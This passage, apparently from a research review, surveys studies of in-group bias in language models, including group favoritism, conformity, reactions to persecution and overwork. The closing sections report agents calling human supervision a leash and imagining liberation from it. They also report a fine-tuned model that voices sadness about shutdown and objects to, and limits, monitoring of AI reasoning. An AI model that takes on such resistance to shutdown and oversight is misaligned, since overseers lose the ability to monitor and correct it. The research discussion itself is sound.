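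The positive correlations among advantaged groups were also larger than the negative ones among disadvantaged groups. If these correlations reflect real effects, contact could increase total support for change even though it slightly reduces support among the people who need change most. One reason to expect this, according to *Support for Social Change Among Members of Advantaged Groups*, is that people who see a sharp line between "us" and "them" favor their own side, which can keep them from supporting change for others. But a majority member risks very little by telling a researcher that she supports equality. The advantaged students in the experiment with course credits had something to lose, and they favored themselves. If majorities usually give up advantages only under pressure, a small loss of pressure from the minority could matter more than a larger gain in the majority's sympathy.

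### Three proposals for keeping demands alive

One proposal is dual identity, in which people keep their smaller group identity alongside the larger one. The experiments by Ufkes and colleagues support this, because participants were no less willing to act when they had both identities in mind. Bu's data suggest that many people already combine the two. Black respondents averaged about .7 for American identification and .8 for identification as people of color, on scales from 0 to 1. Those who identified more strongly as Black also tended to identify more strongly as American (correlations of .29 to .32).

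A shared identity may still weaken demands for change, however. The survey of Kurds in Europe suggests that the two identities have opposite effects on protest, so adding the larger one should reduce willingness to protest at least a little, and an experiment can easily miss a small drop. Bu also cites research suggesting that strong identification with the larger group can pacify members of a disadvantaged group even when they identify strongly with their own. In the Colgate experiment, white students did not become less prejudiced or more helpful when a Black student presented himself as both Black and a Colgate student, so even if a dual identity preserves a minority's demands, it may not make the majority more willing to meet them.

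A second proposal, which Saguy and colleagues recommend, is that contact should include open acknowledgment of the inequality. Two experiments support it. Reimer and Sengupta report that positive contact made disadvantaged people more willing to take collective action when the advantaged person called the inequality illegitimate (Becker and others, 2013) or expressed support for social change (Droogendyk and others, 2016). These are the only experiments in the meta-analysis that compared contact with no contact.

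Hearing a member of the advantaged group call the inequality unfair may work because it confirms that the grievance is real and suggests that protest would find allies. If so, it would strengthen recognition of inequality and confidence in the group's power, two of the beliefs that weakened in the experiments by Ufkes and colleagues. But the advantaged person has to be willing to say it. According to the title of Becker and colleagues' paper, the outcome depends on what advantaged people "say (or don't say)". In many friendships across group lines, the subject rarely comes up.

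The third proposal is to treat the larger identity as a source of shared rules that the advantaged group is breaking. Martin Luther King did this in 1963 when he described the Declaration of Independence as a promissory note on which America had defaulted. The survey of Russian speakers in Estonia, Finland and Norway fits this argument, because respondents who had turned away from the nation were less willing to act against injustice. But the survey cannot show what caused what, and in the second experiment by Ufkes and colleagues, reminding participants that they were American lowered their recognition of inequality. Researchers could test the idea by reminding some minority participants only that they are American and others that Americans have promised each other equal rights.

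Open acknowledgment of inequality therefore has the best experimental support, since it increased willingness to act compared with no contact. The evidence for dual identity supports a weaker claim, that it avoids the drop in willingness that a common identity alone produces. The appeal to shared rules is plausible, but the evidence for it here is only correlational. Even the stronger evidence comes from a handful of experiments, and what people say they would do after a short laboratory session may differ from what they do when a protest could cost them a day's wages.

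### A grievance removed or a grievance silenced

Members of a disadvantaged group may complain less because they are treated more fairly, because they have stopped noticing unfair treatment, or because they still notice it but think that complaining is useless or would embarrass their friends. Surveys of perceived injustice cannot distinguish fairer treatment from a failure to notice unfair treatment, and surveys of willingness to protest cannot distinguish between any of the three explanations.

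To tell whether a grievance has gone, become less noticeable to people, or just gone unvoiced, researchers need a measure of treatment that does not depend on the opinions of the people affected. For ethnic minorities, this could be pay records for people with the same job and experience, or employers' replies to identical applications under different names. If perceived injustice falls, the grievance has at least partly gone if the pay gap has closed, but people have become less aware of it if the gap is unchanged. If people still report injustice in an anonymous survey but no longer raise it at work, they still perceive it and have only stopped voicing it.

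In the experiment with course credits, which included such a measure, disadvantaged students who had talked about common ground were more hopeful than those who had talked about differences, although advantaged students favored their own group in both cases. An extended version could also measure how closely complaints track unfairness. Researchers would create either a shared identity or two separate ones, randomly assign a fair or unfair division of credits, and let students complain privately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of students with separate identities complain about an unfair division and 10 percent about a fair one. If a shared identity lowers the first figure to 40 percent and leaves the second at 10, it has made students less likely to object to the same unfair treatment.

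In another part of the experiment, the advantaged students would divide the credits themselves. If a shared identity led them to divide the credits more evenly, and students were still as likely to complain about an unfair division, the shared identity would have removed some of the reason to complain. It could also make the advantaged group somewhat fairer while making the disadvantaged group slower to object to the unfairness that remains.

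## Whether language models have group loyalties

The studies so far are all about people, who grow up in groups and suffer when others mistreat them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, doesn't grow up in a group or lose wages to discrimination. But developers train these models on huge amounts of human writing, which includes a great deal about "us" and "them". Models might therefore react to the mistreatment of a group much as people do, but only if the models favor a group to begin with.

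A model learns by repeatedly predicting the next word of a text, checking the prediction and adjusting its settings slightly. If writers usually follow "we are" with something flattering and "they are" with something less kind, a model that predicts well will do the same, even if it has no feelings about any group. Developers then train most models further to follow instructions and give answers people approve of, which can weaken habits from the original text.

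Researchers usually assign a model to a group in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, with a line such as "You have been assigned to Group Blue". This is about as arbitrary as Tajfel's division of schoolboys by their supposed taste in paintings. A model also has real group memberships, since it is an AI and belongs to a family of models from the same developer.

Favoritism in language models has two main explanations. One is that models inherit something like social identity from human writing, and so tend to favor whatever group the prompt assigns them to. The other is that they copy behavior in the prompt, and favor their group mainly when the prompt shows its members favoring each other.

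### How models complete "We are" and "They are"

In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues looked for inherited favoritism in 77 models. Each model wrote 2,000 sentences beginning with "We are" or "They are", and a separate program classified each one as positive, neutral or negative.

In the 56 models that could simply continue the text, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 percent higher after "We are" than after "They are". For example, if 30 percent of a model's "They are" sentences were positive, about 45 percent of its "We are" sentences would be. The odds of a negative sentence were 115 percent higher after "They are" than after "We are". Human-written sentences from four large collections of web text showed the same pattern, with differences of 68 and 70 percent.

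Hu and colleagues also tested whether the training text causes the pattern. They trained several models further on posts by US Republicans and Democrats. The difference between "we" and "they" sentences in the odds of being positive rose from 86 to 361 percent, and the difference in the odds of being negative rose from 83 to 550 percent. They then trained GPT-2, a small early model, on the same posts with all positive "we" sentences and negative "they" sentences removed. Its bias stayed close to the original level or fell below it.

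This is good evidence that models learn the habit from their training text. It is weaker evidence of loyalty, because the "we" in these sentences does not refer to the model. For example, one GPT-2 sentence began "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds like text from a band's website. Organizations write many of the sentences that begin with "We are", and they tend to praise themselves. Models trained further to follow instructions or please users also generally showed less bias, and most people use models of that kind.

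Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2025), in *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups*, assigned group identities to language models. A prompt told the model, for example, that it was a white person, and then described something that had happened to a white or a Black person, such as a series of job rejections. The model rated how strongly that person had felt an emotion, from 0 to 100. Three small models generally predicted stronger emotions when the person described shared the model's assigned race, nationality or religion.

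The gap was much smaller in a larger model. For nationality, it was 2.40 standard deviations in a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters and 0.33 in a version with 70 billion, based on the spread of each model's average ratings for different pairs of groups. For religion, the larger version showed no clear gap. The gap may therefore shrink as models improve, but four models are too few to establish this.

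### Whether models prefer AI-written text

If models were loyal to other AIs, they might favor what other AIs produce. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had five models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and one by a model. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 89 percent of the time, while human judges chose them 36 percent of the time. The gap was smaller for papers (78 against 61 percent) and films (70 against 58 percent).

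The human figures are rough, since only 13 people took part. The figures for the models may understate their preference for AI descriptions, because some models often chose whichever description came first. Suppose a model picks the first description 80 percent of the time regardless of content, and chooses the AI description in 90 percent of the remaining cases. Because the researchers showed each pair in both orders, the model would choose the AI description only 58 percent of the time overall.

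A more basic difficulty is that the prompts did not say who wrote each text. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, argued that the models may simply favor a certain style, or that the AI descriptions may have been more polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Yu et al*, answered that human judges should also have preferred better writing. But they accepted that the models may have been responding to style, in what they called a "halo effect", and said they used identity mostly as a helpful way to understand the experiment. They also pointed out that human sellers lose out whatever the reason for the preference.

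Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed the data and found further support for the style explanation. Because the five models had served as both writers and judges, Żatuchin could compare how often they chose their own descriptions with how often they chose those of other models. For products, they preferred their own description to the human one 78.8 percent of the time, and another model's description to the human one 77.5 percent of the time. Across all three kinds of item, the advantage for a model's own text was 1.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The analysis would probably have detected an advantage of 3.4 points or more.

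So a model did not noticeably favor its own writing over its competitors'. It could still favor AIs in general, but familiarity is a simpler explanation. Żatuchin cites work by Wataoka and others in which models gave higher scores to text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by labeling each description as written by a human or an AI, and sometimes swapping the labels.

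### Whose wrong answers models follow

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, did use labels. They adapted an experiment in which Abrams and others tested whether people would repeat an obviously wrong answer. They gave 12 models that anyone can download nine kinds of task, including comparing lines, answering science questions and solving logic puzzles. Each model saw seven other participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers measured conformity as the share of trials in which the model switched from the answer it had given alone to the group's answer.

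Without labels, conformity was 13.3 percent. In the labeled conditions, the model was told in one sentence which group it belonged to, and each answer was labeled with that participant's group.

| Groups | Wrong majority from the model's own group | Wrong majority from the other group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group Blue and Group Green | 16.4% | 4.2% | 12.2 points |
| Model's own family and GPT models | 16.4% | 6.9% | 9.5 points |
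| AIs and humans | 17.4% | 11.8% | 5.6 points |

The models followed an AI majority more often than an unlabeled one. They followed a human majority slightly less often than an unlabeled one (11.8 versus 13.3 percent), but the difference was not significant. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training to respect human input may prevent the usual discounting of human answers. Alternatively, the models may assume that unlabeled participants in a study are human, in which case the comparison is between two human majorities.

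The arbitrary colors made the largest difference. If the models were attached to other AIs because they are AIs, a real shared category should matter more than an invented one. Respect for human input may have narrowed the gap between AIs and humans, but it cannot explain why colors also mattered more than model families. The effects were small by human standards. In the experiment by Abrams and others, conformity was 32 percent without groups, 58 percent when the majority came from the participant's own group and 8 percent when it came from another.

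Reasoning also made the labels matter less. When Soffer and colleagues told the models to work through the problem before answering, conformity to an unlabeled majority fell from 13.3 to 6.7 percent. Averaged over the three kinds of group, conformity was 8.1 percent when the majority belonged to the model's own group and 5.6 percent when it belonged to the other, and neither differed significantly from 6.7 percent. Only the color labels still had a small effect, with 8.0 percent for the model's own color and 4.8 percent for the other. People who have worked out an answer themselves have less need to consider who else gave it, and the same may be true of models.

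Labels can also change how often a model conforms without assigning the model to a group. Models followed a wrong majority 19.6 percent of the time when the prompt called its members "safety-aligned", and 6.2 percent when it said they were not. A color may similarly serve as a hint about whose answers to use. But when one participant from the other group gave the correct answer, conformity to a wrong majority from the model's own group rose to 21.4 percent on average, compared with 16.7 percent when nobody dissented. A model that used the other participants' answers only as information should have moved toward the correct answer.

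Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, found a similar preference using invented personal descriptions. They gave a model one description, then had two other agents, one with a similar description and one with a different description, argue for different wrong answers. Models that had first answered correctly were more likely to switch to the similar agent's answer, and the preference grew with the similarity. It nearly disappeared when the researchers removed the descriptions, which were a few lines in the prompt.

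### When generosity has a cost

A model loses nothing by following the wrong people. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested whether models still favor their group when they have to give something up for it. It also makes the most direct argument that models copy what they have observed.

The experiments used fifteen OpenAI models, and Chen repeated the main tests on three Claude models. In each trial, eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other. A log showed each agent what it had given and received, and which group everyone belonged to. The agents then made separate test decisions, some with the log and some without it.

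In one version of the task, an agent divided ten points between two others and could keep none, much as Tajfel's schoolboys did. In the other version, the agent could also keep points, so it gave up every point it awarded to someone else. Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to a member of its own group minus the points it gave to a member of the other group.

Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the costless version, meaning that just seeing the group names raised favoritism by more than 3 points. Their typical effect fell from between 6 and 7 points to about 2 when giving had a cost. GPT-5.6 Terra's results show how the label and the history combine.

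| Favoritism in GPT-5.6 Terra | Costless | Costly |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the label, without a history | 9.57 | 2.25 |
| Further effect of ten rounds of history | 0.43 | 7.75 |
| Total | 10.00 | 10.00 |

In the costless version, the label alone led Terra to give about 9.8 points to its own group and 0.2 to the other. That left history little room to increase favoritism, which cannot exceed 10. In the costly version, the label alone produced only 2.25 points of favoritism, but after ten rounds Terra kept nothing and gave all ten points to its own group. Running only the costless version would have suggested that the label accounted for almost all of the favoritism.

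The drop from 9.57 to 2.25 exaggerates how much the agents' preference for their own group weakens when they can keep points. An agent that keeps points has fewer to give away, so the gap between the groups shrinks even if its preference stays the same. In one test of the prompt's wording, agents that could keep points kept about four of the ten, and the label effect was about 2.6. If the agents would have split the rest evenly without labels, they gave about 4.3 points to their own group and 1.7 to the other. That is about 70 percent to their own group, although Chen describes the split as almost even.

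The same problem makes the effect of a history look larger. Agents in most models kept 3.4 to 8.7 points without a history but at most 2.8 with one, so they had more to give and more room to favor someone. Part of Terra's 7.75 points may reflect greater generosity that happened to benefit its own group.

History still clearly matters. In many models its effect grew with the number of rounds, and in most it extended to newcomers who carried a group label but had never played. But the size of the effect depended on the wording of the prompt. In GPT-4.1 mini, it was 3.77 points with the original prompt and -0.10 with a plain-prose version. Chen therefore makes the strong claim about history only for the nine most capable OpenAI models.

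### When an agent's own group favors outsiders

A history of favoritism could strengthen a model's attachment to its group, or the model could just copy the favoritism. To separate these possibilities, Chen replaced the real logs with scripted ones. Chen also hid the group labels in the prompts for the final decision, so an agent had to infer each candidate's group from the log.

When the script showed each group favoring itself, Terra favored its own group by 8.96 points. When everyone split their points evenly, its favoritism fell to 0.24. When members of Terra's own group favored the other group, Terra did too, by 9.01 points. A fixed preference for one's own group would not produce this reversal. All fifteen OpenAI models showed it, although the weakest favored the other group by only 0.83 points.

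In another script, each group favored itself, but the candidate from Terra's group had been stingy toward Terra, while the candidate from the other group had been generous. Terra favored the generous outsider by 8.85 points. Ten other OpenAI models also favored the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

Chen concludes that models conform to their group's observed behavior unless they have better information about an individual. Reciprocity also explains some of these results. When an agent's group favors outsiders, its members have been stingy toward the agent, so an agent that rewards generosity has little reason to give them much. Terra's scores were nearly the same when its whole group favored outsiders (-9.01) as when only the relevant individual had been stingy (-8.85), which suggests that how the individual had treated Terra mattered a lot.

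Repayment cannot explain everything, though. When the log showed only Terra's own past choices, not what anyone had given it, Terra still favored its group by 6.33 points. It seems to have continued its own pattern. Repayment also doesn't directly apply to newcomers, who have never given anyone anything.

A model can keep favoring its group after the labels disappear because it still has a record of who belongs to which group, and researchers may mistake this for a lasting bias. Chen's agents could still match names to groups using the log. When Chen gave the candidates new names, favoritism without labels fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

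Some of the newest models favor neither group by default. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in 590 of 592 replies during the live experiments, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 almost always did the same. But Astra was easy to influence. When a script showed groups favoring themselves, it favored its own group by 5.61 points. In live play, every Astra agent started with an even split, so the agents saw only even splits.

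Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward outsiders much more readily than favoritism toward insiders. It favored its own group by only 0.83 points when the script showed groups favoring themselves, but favored the other group by 3.23 points when its own group had favored that group. Chen suggests that the model has a built-in reluctance to favor its own side.

### Whether models are kinder to other AIs

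Members of a group usually help each other, at least when it is easy. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models respond to the same requests from humans and from AI agents. In most of the requests, the user wanted to gain power, to have someone else lose it, or to take it from someone else. Others, such as requests for dark fiction, shifted no power but were likely to be refused. The researchers rewrote 696 requests so that the user claimed to be an AI agent.

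Models refused AI agents more often than humans in every category of request. The odds of refusal were about twice as high for agents when the user wanted to gain power (an odds ratio of 2.01), remove someone else's (2.24) or take it for themselves (2.13). For requests that shifted no power, the ratio was 1.43. A model that refused 10 percent of humans who wanted to take someone's power would therefore refuse about 19 percent of AI agents with the same request.

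This is hard to reconcile with solidarity among AIs. A loyal group member might still refuse a fellow member something dangerous, and much human writing warns against giving AIs power. But models refused agents more often even when no power was at stake. The gap on requests about power was larger in more capable models, so greater ability does not seem to bring more sympathy for other AIs.

Martorell and colleagues tested only single messages, with reasoning switched off, so their result may not extend to other kinds of help. They cite a study by El Yagoubi and others that, according to its title, found that models leak more personal data to AI agents than to humans. The models that Soffer and colleagues tested also followed AI majorities more often than human ones. Models may therefore treat an AI as a better source of answers than a human, or a safer place to send data, and still be less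 likely to help it gain power.

### Where the two explanations differ

In both explanations, models copy favoritism. They copied it from their training text in the experiments with political posts, and from the prompt in Chen's experiments. The explanations differ on whether a model begins a new conversation already inclined to favor its group. Researchers can test this by giving a model a group label without any history, or a history in which the group does not favor itself.

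The scripted histories are the most serious problem for inherited identity, because a few lines about past choices were enough to turn strong favoritism toward a model's own group into equally strong favoritism toward the other. Inherited identity also doesn't easily explain why Astra, Sonnet and Opus split evenly, since they too learned from large amounts of human text. And it doesn't predict that AI agents were refused more often or that colors had a stronger effect than real categories.

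The main problem for the view that models only copy what they see is that group labels affect them even when they have seen no earlier behavior to copy. Even when giving had a cost, the label alone produced between 0.3 and 4.4 points of favoritism in every OpenAI model except Astra, although those agents had seen nobody favor anyone. The models that followed blue participants over green ones had not seen either group favor its own members. Chen does not deny that the label has some effect, but copying cannot explain the effect in these cases.

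The two views may also be closer than Chen suggests. Chen treats conformity to a group's behavior as an alternative to identity. In self-categorization theory, however, people who see themselves as members of a group adopt its norms, so conforming to one's own group is part of identifying with it. A committed member of a group that values generosity toward outsiders will be generous to them. The reversals therefore rule out a fixed preference for insiders but are consistent with a tendency to follow one's own group.

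The results with colors suggest that models tend to copy their own group. They adopted a wrong answer about four times as often from their own color as from the other (16.4 versus 4.2 percent). A fuller test would show agents the same log, in which Blue members favor each other and Gold members always split evenly, and tell some agents that they are Blue and others that they are Gold. If the Blue agents then favor Blue members while the Gold agents split evenly, rather than both behaving alike, the label has determined whose behavior they copy.

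Developers' later training may explain some results that neither view predicts. It could have taught models to split points fairly, respect human answers and be careful about giving power to AIs, and it might explain why Opus was reluctant to favor its own side. Differences in training would also help explain why researchers disagree. Many of the models Hu and colleagues studied had none of this training, while the newest ones in Chen's experiments had a great deal. A label that sways a small model answering without reasoning may therefore have little effect on a recent model.

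## How language models respond when their group is mistreated

According to the rejection-identification model, people become more attached to their group when others mistreat it. The nearest equivalent for a language model would be to identify more strongly with AIs after learning that people mistreat them. No published study appears to have tested this directly. Chen came closest, using agents in arbitrary groups such as Blue and Gold. Other researchers have mistreated a single agent, or told an agent that it felt threatened by another group.

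### Persecution by another group

After the agents had shared points for ten rounds, Chen wrote three continuations of each agent's log. In the first, nothing unusual happened. In the second, the other group spent five rounds excluding the agent's group, blaming it and robbing it of points. In the third, two named members of the agent's own group persecuted the agent while the other members went along with it. Each agent received all three continuations separately, so Chen could compare its answers after persecution with its answers when nothing unusual had happened.

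The agents then took the version of Chen's test in which they could keep points for themselves. They also rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they identified with each group. Chen subtracted the rating for the other group from the rating for the agent's own group, giving a score between -6 and 6.

Persecution by the other group had no general effect on favoritism across the 15 OpenAI models (p = .40). Compared with when nothing had happened, GPT-4o favored its own group by 2.4 points more, much as the rejection-identification model predicts, and GPT-5.1 by 2.0 points less.

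Some models had little room to show an increase. After the ten ordinary rounds, GPT-5.6 Terra was already giving all its points to its own group, and the most capable models generally rated their identification near the top of the scale even without persecution. The lack of change in these models is therefore weak evidence against the theory. GPT-5.1 is stronger evidence against it, because its favoritism fell.

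GPT-6 Astra, which usually splits its points evenly, had more room to change. Its identification score rose by 4.5 points, and it rose more when the persecution was more severe. This is weaker support for the rejection-identification model than it appears, because the score is the agent's rating of its own group minus its rating of the persecutors. An agent that had rated both groups 5 could gain 4 points just by lowering its rating of the persecutors to 1. The theory predicts that the agent will rate its own group higher, and the difference alone doesn't show how much that rating rose.

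Astra's choices suggest that it had not become attached to its group as a whole. It changed how it treated the agents it knew, but its favoritism toward strangers in its own group stayed at 0.00, however severe the persecution. Chen concludes that Astra was reacting against its persecutors. This reaction did not extend to strangers in the persecutors' group, since Astra treated strangers from both groups equally. People who fit the rejection-identification model would behave differently, because someone who feels closer to other Black people because of racism feels closer to many people she has never met.

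### Paying to leave

When there were only two groups, agents could leave their own only by joining its persecutors, and almost none said they would. After Chen added a neutral third group, about 90 percent of GPT-4.1 mini agents said they would leave, as did 23 to 30 percent of GPT-4o agents. No agent running on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol, o3 or Astra said it would leave.

The agents behaved differently when they could actually leave their group by giving up 3 of their 10 points. Every GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Astra agent left, as did 30 to 72 percent of agents on the leading GPT-5 models, o3 and o4-mini. At least 82 percent of those who left joined the neutral group. In 13 of the 15 models, no agent gave up points to leave when nothing had happened, so the option to leave cannot by itself explain why so many persecuted agents left.

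In another experiment, Chen offered agents a free move to a richer group, which they also rarely accepted. Agents running on eight models never accepted, and those on six others did so at most 10 percent of the time. But when the neutral group invited agents to join, 24 to 80 percent of those that nobody had persecuted left their group, compared with 1 to 7 percent without an invitation.

Chen calls it hidden defection when agents give up three points to leave, but an agent may leave simply because it would lose more by being robbed again. People can flee a town where their neighbors attack them and still feel attached to the community they left. The high exit rates therefore show that agents' statements of loyalty can be a poor guide to their behavior, but not that their identification had fallen.

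The results also fit the withdrawal view better than a simple version of the rejection-identification model, because many agents left once they had somewhere better to go. If the agents in a study cannot leave, researchers could easily mistake the lack of an alternative for loyalty.

### Persecution by one's own group

Agents reacted much more consistently when their own group persecuted them. Their identification score fell by 3 to 9 points and became negative in all 15 models, and between 58 and 100 percent said they would leave. When leaving required giving up 3 points, at least 92 percent did so in 14 of the models.

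In most models, agents also gave less to members of their group other than the two persecutors. They generally kept 8 or 9 of their 10 points instead of giving more to the other group. The persecutors received almost nothing. Agents that watched a fellow member being persecuted also identified less with the group, though the drop was about half as large as the victim's.

Chen then compared four conditions after the betrayal: nothing happened, the persecutors apologized, the persecutors returned the points, or the rest of the group publicly reprimanded the persecutors. The table shows three models' identification scores just after the persecution and 15 rounds later.

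| Model | Nothing | Apology | Points returned | Public reprimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | -2.5 to -2.1 | -2.2 to -0.9 | -2.2 to -0.9 | -2.3 to +0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | -1.5 to -1.3 | -1.3 to -0.1 | -1.3 to +0.3 | -1.2 to +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | -3.9 to -3.2 | -3.9 to -2.1 | -3.9 to -2.0 | -3.9 to -0.9 |

A reprimand worked best in 14 of the 15 models and did the most to restore Terra's generosity. At the end, Terra favored its own group by 9.3 points after a reprimand, 6.9 after getting its points back, 6.1 after an apology and 2.3 if nothing had happened. Even then, agents on the more capable models gave the persecutors almost nothing.

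Chen attributes this to conformity, since a reprimand shows the agent what its group approves of. But the members who had gone along with the persecution have now also taken the victim's side, so an agent that rewards good treatment has reason to be kinder to them. The result also fits the claim that people turn to their group for acceptance. Chen could have separated these explanations by having the group condemn persecution in general without defending the victim.

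Whether the persecutors are outsiders or insiders matters for the rejection-identification model. An attack by outsiders had mixed effects on agents' ties to their group, while an attack by insiders reliably damaged them. Chen found that an attack by insiders also damaged these ties in three Claude models, and that a reprimand again repaired them, but did not test persecution by outsiders on those models.

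### Overworked agents

Imas, Hall and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, examined mistreatment at work. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a team of four and had it summarize a technical document. The experiment comprised 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers varied four things:

- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong.
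- The workers received equal pay, or pay that depended on performance, a coin flip or a rule that favored a human-operated system.
- The manager was either respectful or curt and hierarchical.
- Some agents learned that the company might shut down and replace low performers, while others heard nothing about this.

Afterward, the agents answered questions about politics and work on a scale from 1 to 7. Repeated rejection made all three models rate the system as less legitimate, but only by about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest shift was toward agreeing that society needs radical restructuring. Only Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution, labor unions and the idea that AI companies owe their models fair treatment.

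For Sonnet, perceived legitimacy fell by 0.6 standard deviations. A small drop in points can be this large in standard deviations because a model's answers vary little from one session to the next. If 0.3 points equals 0.6 standard deviations, the standard deviation is only half a point. A change can therefore be large compared with the usual variation even though the model's opinions barely move.

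Rude managers and unequal pay made little difference, while repeated rejections had the clearest effect. This makes it hard to treat the experiment as evidence about discrimination. The pay rule that favored a human-operated system came closest to mistreating AIs as a group, and the rejections had no stated connection with the worker being an AI.

It is also unclear which aspect of the rejections mattered, because the agents in this condition did more work, had a longer conversation and received no useful explanation. A comparison group whose manager asked for just as many revisions but gave good reasons would show whether arbitrary treatment was the cause. This matters because discrimination seems to strengthen people's identification with their group only when they regard the discrimination as illegitimate.

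Imas and colleagues measured political attitudes but did not ask how strongly the agents identified with other AIs. The closest evidence of identification is Sonnet's greater support for fair treatment of models. However, an agent can support this because fair treatment is a common moral principle, just as a person can support better treatment of farm animals without identifying with them.

The researchers also ran a smaller follow-up of 320 sessions in which agents wrote notes to future versions of themselves. The notes usually described the working conditions and rarely mentioned politics. One Gemini agent told its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice" and to look for ways to appeal. New agents then read the notes before doing the easy version of the job. Those that read notes from overworked agents shifted in the same direction as the notes' writers, although their own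 manager treated them well.

Mistreatment does not always lead to anything like solidarity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a case in which a person kept blaming an agent until its behavior resembled helplessness and self-directed harm. The case involved one agent and one person, so it does not test group identity. Still, human writing contains responses to abuse other than solidarity, and a model could reproduce them.

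### Agents under threat

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) divided 25 agents with different personalities into two arbitrary groups in a simulated town. The agents planned their days, met and talked for three simulated days, while the researchers repeatedly added statements to their perceptions and memories. These described the agents as feeling "physically threatened by Group B", feeling that it threatened their traditions, both, or neither.

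Both kinds of threat increased the agents' bias in favor of their own group. The threat to traditions increased this bias somewhat more than the threat to safety and resources did (coefficients of 0.39 and 0.28), but it increased hostile actions less (0.16 and 0.33). When both threats were present, the threat to traditions added almost nothing to hostility. Agents were less hostile after friendly or neutral contact between the groups, even while the threats continued.

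This is some evidence that models can become more partial to a group when it seems to be under attack. But the researchers told the agents that they felt threatened, which supplied part of the response, whereas the rejection-identification model is about how people come to feel that way. Bias toward a group can also rise because an agent thinks worse of outsiders, even if it is no more attached to its own group.

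The choice of model also limits the result. Abdurahman and colleagues wanted to study hostility that models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress, so they used Mistral models. When they made one group larger and separated the groups, the larger group produced most of the hostility. Discrimination theories are usually about smaller or weaker groups, whose members may have more to lose from retaliation.

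Their most useful evidence comes from the model's internal activity. The researchers compared this activity when the model read about threats and when it read similar passages without threats, then added the difference to its activity in new situations. This made its responses somewhat more hostile (by 0.55 standard deviations for threats to safety and 0.78 for threats to traditions). Perceived threat therefore seems to correspond to internal patterns that can influence behavior. This could be true whether the model represents its own situation or that of a character it is playing.

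### What agents write about humans

Researchers can also study what agents write outside threat experiments. In *How Agents Represent Humans*, Xu, Wu and Chang (2026) studied 1.08 million posts and 1.11 million comments by 103,408 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. They searched for general claims about humans and used GPT-5.1 to classify them.

Of the 5,248 sentences that judged humans on ability, morality, friendliness or independence, about 73 percent were negative. Most of these criticized humans' abilities, for example by calling them slow or forgetful. Only about 236 sentences, or 4.5 percent of the 5,248, were negative about friendliness, the category that included complaints about how "humans treat us". The search missed complaints in other wording, but a shared sense of mistreatment does not seem to have been a major theme.

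A few posts went much further, for example by calling human supervision a leash or imagining liberation from human control, and other agents replied in support. The researchers also found 36 posts with comments that used insulting labels such as "meatbags". In 11 cases a commenter repeated such a label, and in 5 of these the commenter had not used one before. This suggests that agents may pick up hostile language from others, but the numbers are too small to show how often this happens.

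An agent that writes "humans treat us" is at least referring to AIs as a group, unlike one that complains about its own manager. But Xu and colleagues only observed what agents wrote. People can give their Moltbook agents rebellious personalities, which may explain some of the hostile posts. The study therefore cannot show that mistreatment made agents identify with each other, or that those who wrote about "us" would give up anything for another AI.

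The researchers also tested whether agents gave less attention to outsiders from other communities on the site, and found no consistent rejection of them. Moltbook therefore looks less tribal than some human forums, but those outsiders were also AIs, so the result is little evidence of how agents divide AIs from humans.

### Whether models see AIs as their group

An experiment on identification with AIs would need a model that treats AIs as a group it belongs to. Some training can bring models closer to this. Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Consciousness Cluster*, trained GPT-4.1 on 600 examples in which an AI said it was conscious and had feelings. The model then expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to people monitoring AIs' reasoning and said AIs deserved moral consideration, although none of these views appeared in the examples.

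The model sometimes acted on them as well. When the researchers asked it to contribute to a plan for monitoring the reasoning of language models, it added limits to protect the models' privacy. These limits would benefit AIs in general, so they are closer to group interest than a model's wish to avoid its own shutdown. But the model acted this way only when asked to contribute, and it remained helpful on tasks it said it disliked. The researchers did not mistreat the model or measure how strongly it identified with other AIs.

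Making a language model claim consciousness does not necessarily make it identify with other AIs. In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of three small models to make them claim consciousness. On a scale from 0 to 10, the amount of mind the models attributed to themselves rose from 2.17 to 7.04, and the amount they attributed to chatbots rose from 2.41 to 6.95. They also attributed much more mind to animals, other technology and natural objects, so the change did not single out AIs as the models' own kind.

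Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026) that a model trained to think it may be conscious and have welfare could act as if it were entitled to rights and become impossible to control. Anthropic writes in its constitution for Claude, which Suleyman quotes, that it does not know whether Claude's interests matter morally but thinks the possibility is serious enough to warrant caution.

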